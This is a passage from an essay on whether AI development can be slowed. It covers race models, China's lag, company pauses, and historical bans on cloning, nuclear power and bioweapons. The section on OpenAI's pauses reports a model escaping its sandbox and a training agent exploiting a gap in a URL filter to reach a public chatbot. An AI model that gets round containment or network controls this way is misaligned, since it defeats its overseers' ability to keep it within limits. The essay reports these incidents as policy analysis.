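This is less than 3 when *d* is above one third. Inspectors can therefore miss more than half of all cheats and still deter cheating, as long as they catch the others in time. But catching them in time is hard. If a few months of secret work could produce a decisive lead, inspectors would need to notice the work within weeks.

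Trust can lead countries to hold back in a stag hunt, where *p*, the probability each assigns to the other holding back, only has to rise past one half, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country gains by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back. Small steps can raise *p*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't restrain anyone, but each side can use it to learn whether the other takes accidents seriously.

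### Racing to the precipice

Those games treat racing as a yes-or-no choice, but a company can also race more or less carefully. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how careful competitors would be.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care which of them succeeds when *e* is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

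The simplest case is one where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and a win that would otherwise have gone to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

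or at full safety, if that figure comes to more than 1. At this point no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Here are the chances of disaster that their formulas give in a few cases:

| Teams, enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
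|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams make disaster more likely in these cases, and less enmity makes it less likely. But if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks. A larger μ also reduces the danger, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less. In the bottom row, two bitter enemies both take every precaution if neither knows how capable it is. So even in a model of a race, competition doesn't always make teams careless. Whether it does depends on how much a team can gain by being careless, which may differ between kinds of AI.

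Surprisingly, information tends to make things worse. Suppose everyone can see that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. This is worth doing if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), the runner-up's payoff from letting the leader win. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety to Δ/*e*, so the smaller its lead, the less careful it can be.

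In the model, the information that does harm is about how capable the teams are. Inspectors would look at what precautions the teams take, so the model isn't an argument against inspections. Its teams also can't make binding promises about safety or decide not to build AI. The model is therefore better evidence of how dangerous an unregulated race would be than of whether one has to take place.

In 2013 Armstrong and his coauthors thought AI researchers were close to the "nobody knows" column, because the researchers had no idea how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Companies and independent testers now publish scores for each new model, so anyone can estimate who is ahead and by how much.

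### How far behind China is

The best evidence about China comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because Chinese companies make the strongest ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the score of each major open-weight model and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

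A lag like this changes daily. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it has fallen another day behind each day since, though the model hasn't changed. The figure also depends on the test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a comparison for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months before. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers tune their models to questions they can see. American companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released, as Raschka points out, and so may Chinese ones.

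China is somewhere between three months and a year behind the United States. That gap is small enough to worry an American company considering a two-year pause, but it is a poor reason to refuse a six-week one.

American companies have much closer rivals at home than in China. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general capability index, and a new Google model tied with one that Anthropic had released slightly earlier. If any of these three companies paused alone, the others would probably pass it long before a Chinese company did. This domestic competition puts the most pressure on each company, but it is also the easiest to regulate, because a single government could make the same rule for all three.

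The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in scores. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Each delivers roughly a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei would therefore produce around 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, and they expect it still to be about four years behind in 2030. Chinese companies also use foreign chips, so China as a whole is less far behind than Huawei. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States.

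A shortage of chips seems to hold China back more than a lack of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. China therefore has over two fifths of the US data-centre capacity, but only about a seventh of its AI computing power. The shortage affects Chinese companies' customers as well as their research. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot published the model's weights, which let other organisations run it on their own machines.

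### Catching up and checking up

Chinese companies are only months behind despite having so little computing power, partly because following takes less work than leading. A follower already knows that a problem has a solution and can often read how somebody solved it. Parekh (2026) lists three other forms of help that Chinese companies have had from America: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the answers of American models, which they use to train their own. In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three.

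If these measures work, the lag should grow. A pause by the American leaders would also slow any rivals who copy them. But China has plenty of electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026) describe in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* how its boom in power generation could help it narrow the gap. Open-weight models also help everyone else catch up, including people no treaty would cover.

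Most of the facts that make enforcement easier concern hardware. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and most of Nvidia's competitors. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and China can't buy them. Somala and Bye think China probably won't succeed in developing its own advanced machines until after 2030. Until then, a few governments could limit how many advanced chips anyone gets, or require manufacturers to track where each one goes. The basement rebels whom Verdon worries about could still run small models, but they would struggle to get enough chips to train a frontier model.

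Large data centres are also hard to hide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images to examine one of China's biggest sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each building and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers could use. Blurred fans in one image and what looked like vapour in another showed that buildings were operating. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside, and concluded that the site had as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

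This is impressive work for outsiders without access to the site, but it would not be enough for a treaty. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, so they couldn't tell whether Huawei was obeying a limit of 100,000. Estimates for the whole country are even less certain. Everlyn and colleagues found that published figures for China's total data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. A satellite also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To check that, each country would have to let inspectors into the other's data centres or trust monitoring devices on the chips.

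A limit on computing power would also need regular tightening. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 12,500 in two years and would be much easier to conceal.

China and the United States would also have to agree on what to limit. Freezing each country's total computing power would preserve an American lead of about seven to one, which China seems unlikely to accept. A limit on the size of any single training run would affect American companies first, so China might find it more attractive. Export controls keep China behind and give the United States something to bargain with, but they also give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that nobody else can cut off. If China succeeded,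 an agreement that relies on TSMC and ASML would be much harder to enforce.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This fits both the figures and the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a larger lead leaves room for more safety. But the argument justifies only as much caution as the lead allows, and the United States would need China's cooperation to go further.

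### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic is a useful test of the race argument because it had publicly promised to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this unilateral commitment.

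Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had hoped that clear thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. Finally, one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that the old policy required at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that protecting models from theft by the most capable governments was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

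Anthropic also made the race argument directly. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's warning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might well do the same, since it would refuse to hold back alone but still call for a rule that bound everyone.

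This is real evidence of competitive pressure, because Anthropic had staked much of its reputation on the promise. But competition wasn't the only difficulty, since a company with no rivals would still have struggled to interpret the biology tests and keep out foreign spies. Anthropic is also explaining its own conduct, and pressure from competitors is a more flattering reason than a wish for revenue. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments it finds reasonable itself, although he credits it with admitting this openly.

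Later in the year Anthropic did hold back alone. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and doubted that the industry should regulate itself. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no incident had forced the decision and that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened.

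Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay, though a simple version of the race argument predicts that they would. The shares may have risen because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise doesn't show that investors rewarded the delay.

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He relies instead on what he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Competition for staff can therefore push companies towards caution as well as away from it. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.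 Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also encouraging others to race towards superintelligence, which he thinks is a bad trade if even Anthropic's own standards are too low.

A six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that Anthropic promised in 2023, and it is shorter than the smallest estimate of China's lag. The company has said it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by January. If OpenAI or Google has released a stronger model by then, extending the delay would be much better evidence that a company can hold back alone.

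## Technologies that were banned, paused or abandoned

Anthropic's delay may last only weeks, but governments and scientists have held back from some technologies for decades. Barnett and colleagues accept this. They think people can restrain a technology if substitutes work about as well and cost little more, as with nuclear power, or if its benefits would take decades to arrive, as with human cloning. But they think efforts to stop a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", which they expect from AI.

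This decisive-advantage hypothesis is easier to test than the claim that progress is inevitable. One clear case of people giving up a technology that promised a large advantage soon, and that had no good substitute, would refute it. But anyone testing it has to judge the advantage as people saw it beforehand. Otherwise a defender could say that if nobody built something, it wasn't worth building. Barnett and his coauthors allow that people may delay such a technology or regulate its use, so a delay alone wouldn't refute the hypothesis.

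Here is how five well-known cases compare:

| Technology | Closest substitute | Means of enforcement | How long restraint has held | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a baby | Ordinary fertility treatment | National laws and medical licences | Since 1997 | None confirmed |
| Editing genes that a child will pass on | Testing embryos and choosing among them | National laws and scientists' disapproval | Since the editing tool CRISPR appeared in 2012 | Three children in China |
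| Nuclear power in Italy | Gas and imported electricity | Referendums and law | Since 1987 | None |
| Supersonic airliners over the United States | Slower jets | Aviation regulator | 1973 to at least 2025 | None by airlines |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | A treaty without inspectors | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union and South Africa, among others |

### Cloning and gene editing

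In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. Dozens of countries then outlawed cloning a human baby. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet nobody is known to have produced a cloned child there or anywhere else.

Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but argue that it would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. This seems right, since a country that had started cloning its best physicists in 1998 would now have clones no older than about 27, a few of whom might not have chosen physics.

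Cloning was also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts. Chinese researchers who first cloned monkeys by a similar method transferred 79 embryos into 21 females and got two healthy babies. Similar odds in people would mean many miscarriages and perhaps some very sick children. Forgoing human cloning took little self-control, since it carried these risks and offered most parents nothing that a fertility clinic couldn't already give them.

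Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA so that the child and its descendants carry the change, is a harder test of restraint because it could benefit the first child born. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and scientists elsewhere condemned him and did not rush to follow. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but he has not announced any births.

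Grace (2022) notes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that countries have barely pursued embryo editing, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. This suggests that restraint doesn't always need a treaty. But embryo editing doesn't offer an overwhelming advantage yet. Most couples who risk passing on a single-gene disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing could do more than testing to produce much cleverer children, but thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, each very slightly, and nobody knows how to edit that many safely. If someone learns how, the taboo will face a much more serious test. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

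### Nuclear power

The research group AI Impacts examines nuclear power as a valuable technology that many countries rejected. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that safety oversight in the United States made plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, reactors had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants and discouraged small experiments with designs, so builders had fewer chances to learn. This helped keep nuclear power expensive, whereas subsidies made solar power cheap by getting people to buy a lot of it.

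The group also describes a lopsided incentive for regulators. Everyone blames a regulator who approves a reactor that melts down, but hardly anyone gives the regulator credit for one that runs safely for 40 years, and nobody punishes officials for failing to approve a safe reactor. This helps explain how agencies can hold back a technology even when doing so costs billions.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries gave up $1 billion to $10 billion in value a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives, though the group's summary gives a figure of tens of billions of dollars a year in some cases. Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, and shut the last three in 2023. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out was costing about $12 billion a year, mostly because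 burning more coal and gas caused around 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

So nuclear power fits the decisive-advantage hypothesis, but only if "nearly as cheap" refers to electricity bills. Coal was a good substitute for people using the electricity, but its smoke harmed the people who breathed it. The restraint was also limited to some countries. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors and sells some of it to Italy, so Italians still use nuclear power even though their country refuses to produce it.

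Rising demand can undo this kind of restraint. Belgium repealed its planned nuclear phase-out in 2025. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. The reactor next to it partly melted down in 1979, in the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power.

### Supersonic airliners

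Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time, from 1976 until 2003. No airliner has flown as fast since. Its retirement is weak evidence that people can choose to hold a technology back, though people often cite it as proof that technology can go backwards. Concorde ended mainly because it had too few customers.

In the 1960s airlines took options on more than 70 Concordes. Then oil prices soared, and the Boeing 747 made slower flights much cheaper. Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger as a 747. In the end only the British and French national airlines flew it, with 14 aircraft between them.

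The US government made two deliberate choices against supersonic airliners. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for Boeing's, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom. The ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, where a fast aircraft might have found customers, and gave engineers little reason to design a quieter one. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it. Supersonic flight fits the hypothesis well because slower jets reach the same destinations, and half a century of restraint may turn out to have been a long delay.

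### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969. The weapons were of limited use to the United States because germs take days to make anyone ill, the wind can carry them back to the people who released them, and the country already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Cheap weapons of mass destruction would also have helped weaker countries more than the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or keeping such weapons, came into force in 1975 with no inspection system.

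The Soviet Union had helped sponsor the treaty but secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug business. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not understand how large the programme was until one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

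This case only partly fits the hypothesis. The Soviet Union had the same substitute as the United States, a huge nuclear arsenal, but built biological weapons anyway, so a good substitute makes restraint easier without guaranteeing it. But the Soviet cheating did not set off an arms race. The United States did not restart its programme, and as far as anyone knows, no country has used biological weapons on a large scale since Japan did so in China during the Second World War.

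The United States could safely hold back even while the Soviet Union cheated, because a secret stock of anthrax gave the Soviet Union no advantage. A secret AI programme might give a country one. The Soviet Union hid its weapons for almost two decades, and anyone negotiating an AI treaty should probably assume that a government will try to hide an AI programme too.

### Encryption and spinning machines

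Barnett and colleagues also give examples of restraint that failed. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Companies could readily sell software abroad only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits long, which allowed about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, found the right key for a test message in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations. There are about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible 128-bit keys.

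The export restrictions on encryption collapsed because software is easy to copy. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free encryption program called PGP that spread abroad in 1991. The government investigated him for three years but never charged him, though Barnett and his coauthors say that it prosecuted developers. PGP's supporters later exported the program as a printed book, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while letting officials obtain the key, but hardly anyone wanted one. By 2000 the government had lifted most of its export restrictions.

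Britain's attempt to keep technology from spreading abroad was older and lasted longer. Parliament began banning the export of textile machinery in 1774 and also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for New York in 1789, having memorized the designs. By the end of 1790 he had a water-powered mill running in Rhode Island. Parliament repealed the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

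These cases show that technology can get past a border, but they are weaker support for Barnett and his coauthors' argument, because neither government was trying to do without the technology. Britain used spinning machines widely, and American banks and spies used strong encryption. Both governments wanted to keep an advantage for themselves, which gave everyone else a strong reason to get round the rules. People who agree to give up a technology together don't create the same incentive, though they may still be tempted to cheat.

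The two failures show that rules work badly when they restrict something people can memorise or store on a disk. AI partly resembles encryption, since anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. Training a frontier model is more like building a nuclear power station, because it needs scarce chips and large data centres. AI Impacts thinks lessons from nuclear power will apply better to training, but notes that a data centre's purpose is harder to recognise than a reactor's.

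### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the better test of whether people can control technology, because nothing else can do what they do. They point out that many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread. However, far fewer countries did so than informed people had expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

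Many other countries could have built nuclear weapons. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that 40 countries or more knew how. Sweden worked on a bomb and gave up in the 1960s. Taiwan and South Korea stopped under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart.

Governments tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in several ways. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. Suppliers restricted exports of equipment, and the United States discouraged its allies from building their own weapons by offering them protection and threatening to withdraw it. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq. These measures sometimes failed. North Korea joined the treaty but left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

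The decisive-advantage hypothesis can explain Japan and West Germany fairly well if American protection counts as a substitute for a bomb, but that doesn't explain South Africa, which had no such protector. Counting protection as a substitute also makes the hypothesis much less threatening to people who want to restrain AI. If a friendly country's promise can substitute for the most powerful weapon ever made, governments can create substitutes by negotiating. For example, a country that gave up frontier AI might accept guaranteed access to someone else's.

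People failed to prevent or abolish nuclear weapons, but they did limit their spread. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what they were trying to prevent. For AI, limiting the spread may not be enough. AI Impacts observes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so someone worried about nuclear waste will think two power stations are about twice as bad as one. A single AI system, however, might endanger the whole world, in which case the world would not be safe even if only nine countries had one. But if the worry is that machines will take everyone's jobs, limiting their spread would help a great deal, because people in the other countries would keep their jobs, at least until competition from the nine eliminated them.

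### Grace's list

Grace disputes the assumption, common among people worried about AI, that slowing a technology would be radical and unheard of. She lists valuable technologies that she thinks concerns about safety or ethics have greatly slowed, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering, recreational drugs, fracking and much medical research.

One of her examples is vaccines against strep A, the bacterium that causes strep throat and can lead to rheumatic heart disease. American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. Strep A kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide, which would be about 15 million deaths over a 30-year ban. Most of those people would probably have died even without the ban, which can't have been the only obstacle, since there is still no licensed vaccine two decades after it ended.

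Grace also cites technologies that were slow to develop even though nobody was trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing around 300,000 Americans a year at the start of that decade. If economic forces were as strong as people think, she reasons, someone would have tried sooner. She concludes that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

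Penicillin's 11-year delay is good evidence against a fixed timetable, but weaker evidence that people can restrain a technology, because nobody chose the delay. Some items on the list are also doubtful examples of restraint. Several countries banned fracking, while the United States used it to become the world's largest oil producer. Grace herself says that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may belong on the list or may simply not be very useful.

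She also suggests that some kinds of AI may not be tempting to build. If an AI would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, no one has an economic incentive to build it, and building it would be a mistake. This is correct, but as in the race between two countries, developers' decisions depend on how large they believe the risk is.

### How AI Impacts looked for cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test than Grace's list. It collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes cloning if people held back mainly because it didn't work well, and Concorde if they did so mainly because it lost money. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching what others have written, then pick a promising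 one and answer a standard set of questions about it.

By late 2023 they had investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. They had also listed about a dozen cases that they had not investigated, including airships and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Geoengineering and human challenge trials come closer than nuclear power to the kind of case that would refute Barnett and his coauthors.

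Geoengineering here means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that by the middle of the century it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Nobody has done it, because scientists and environmental groups have opposed even small experiments. One reason they give is that nobody has shown the method to be safe, which is hard to do without experiments. AI Impacts reports that the number of research papers rose more than twentyfold within two years after a prominent scientist broke the taboo on the subject in 2006. This suggests that a few respected scientists can hold back research in a field or allow it to grow.

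The group's biggest doubt about its own cases is whether any particular actor could have collected the benefits. This doubt seems weaker for geoengineering than for the other two. A country that received 1% of the benefit would gain at least $10 billion a year, enough to pay the entire cost even at the top of the range, and dozens of governments could afford it. But most of the estimated benefit lies in the future, so the temptation to act is probably not yet at its strongest. A country that acted alone would also be blamed for any drought that followed.

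In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts thinks such trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month earlier. In a table, it estimates that not running them led to the loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives, although its summary mentions only "many thousands" of lives. The first COVID-19 challenge trial took place after several vaccines had already passed ordinary trials. Ethics boards were an obstacle to running one earlier, and a company that ignored them would have been unable to continue working in medicine.

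An earlier Covid-19 vaccine offered a quick and very large advantage, and it had no close substitute. This makes it the nearest thing to a counterexample among the cases AI Impacts studied, though not a clear one. Pfizer would not have earned much more by selling vaccines a month sooner, since people would have bought them anyway and factories could not have supplied everyone at once. Governments all wanted a vaccine and had more to gain from speed than Pfizer did, but only some gave in to the temptation to cut corners. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the large trials that other countries waited for.

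### OpenAI's two pauses

AI companies have also begun to pause their own work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones went ahead.

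OpenAI slowed its AI training for two reasons. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company also had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be good enough at hacking to reach the level its safety policy calls "Critical". OpenAI wrote that the new precautions had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

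Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join in. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it had said days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that neither company was stopping.

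The second halt was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes how, on 20 September, an AI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during training reached a public chatbot instead. It had found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences by attacking them. Work resumed on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds.

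These pauses are evidence against the strongest form of the race argument, in which a leading company can't stop even briefly without falling behind. OpenAI stopped twice in two months, without waiting for anyone else, and in October one of its models still shared first place on Epoch AI's index. But the second pause lasted 11 days, which is far shorter than China's lag and too little time for a rival in California to do much.

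OpenAI also wanted to fix the fault out of self-interest, since a model that breaks into other people's computers can bring lawsuits and frighten investors. Because the harm would fall partly on the company, the pauses don't meet AI Impacts' definition of a resisted temptation. Like an airline that grounds its aircraft to replace a faulty part, OpenAI was being careful without giving up the technology.

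Molecular biologists went further in 1974. A group led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, because nobody knew how dangerous they were. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists replaced it with safety rules. *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Guardian, cites this ban and the successful regulation that followed as proof that people can restrain a valuable technology. Like OpenAI, the biologists expected to resume their work, and by 1978 researchers had bacteria producing human insulin. But their pause covered a whole field in many countries for seven months, before any accident had occurred. They also faced less commercial pressure than AI companies do now, since few of them had shareholders waiting for results.

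OpenAI does not seem to think it can go much further alone. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says its pause puts it at a competitive disadvantage. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want developers to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. In 2019, Altman told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible."

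### What a selected set of cases can establish

Barnett, Grace and AI Impacts all chose cases they already knew had succeeded or failed. This is a reasonable way to find out whether something can happen. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, and that one case is enough to show that countries can do so, however unusual it was.

Collecting examples of technologies that people resisted is a bad way to find out how often they resist them. Suppose people have faced 500 tempting technologies since 1900. If they resisted 2% of them, there would be 10 cases to find, and if they resisted 40%, there would be 200. A researcher who stopped after finding 10 would have a list of the same length either way.

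The same problem affects lists of failed restraint. Barnett and his coauthors cite nuclear weapons, the printing press, British machinery and encryption. Even if restraint worked half the time, four cases drawn at random would all be failures one time in 16. These four were not drawn at random, so they are even weaker evidence of how often restraint fails. The cases in both kinds of list also influence one another. For instance, fear of nuclear war made people more afraid of nuclear power, so counting the two as separate successes would exaggerate the evidence.

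Estimating how often people choose not to build a promising technology requires a list of such technologies made before anyone knew what would happen to them. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published one in 1967, with 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the year 2000. When Richard Albright checked the list in 2002, he judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, although about 80% of those in computing and communications had. The higher rate is discouraging for anyone who hopes that progress in computing will stall. Many of the missing inventions were probably too difficult or too expensive, and nobody has checked how many of them people could have built but decided not to.

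## How inevitability is argued in AI policy

Politicians and company leaders often talk as if AI's course were settled, although there is no complete record of the technologies that earlier generations turned down. Some do this to argue against limits on AI, some to argue that their country must win a race, and some to persuade people to adapt instead of resisting. An argument that serves one of these purposes can undermine another. For example, if no one can change who builds advanced AI first, there is no point in trying to win.

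### Against limits

The simplest argument against limits is that they can't work. In *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes an effective-accelerationist manifesto describing technocapital as an engine that "cannot be stopped."

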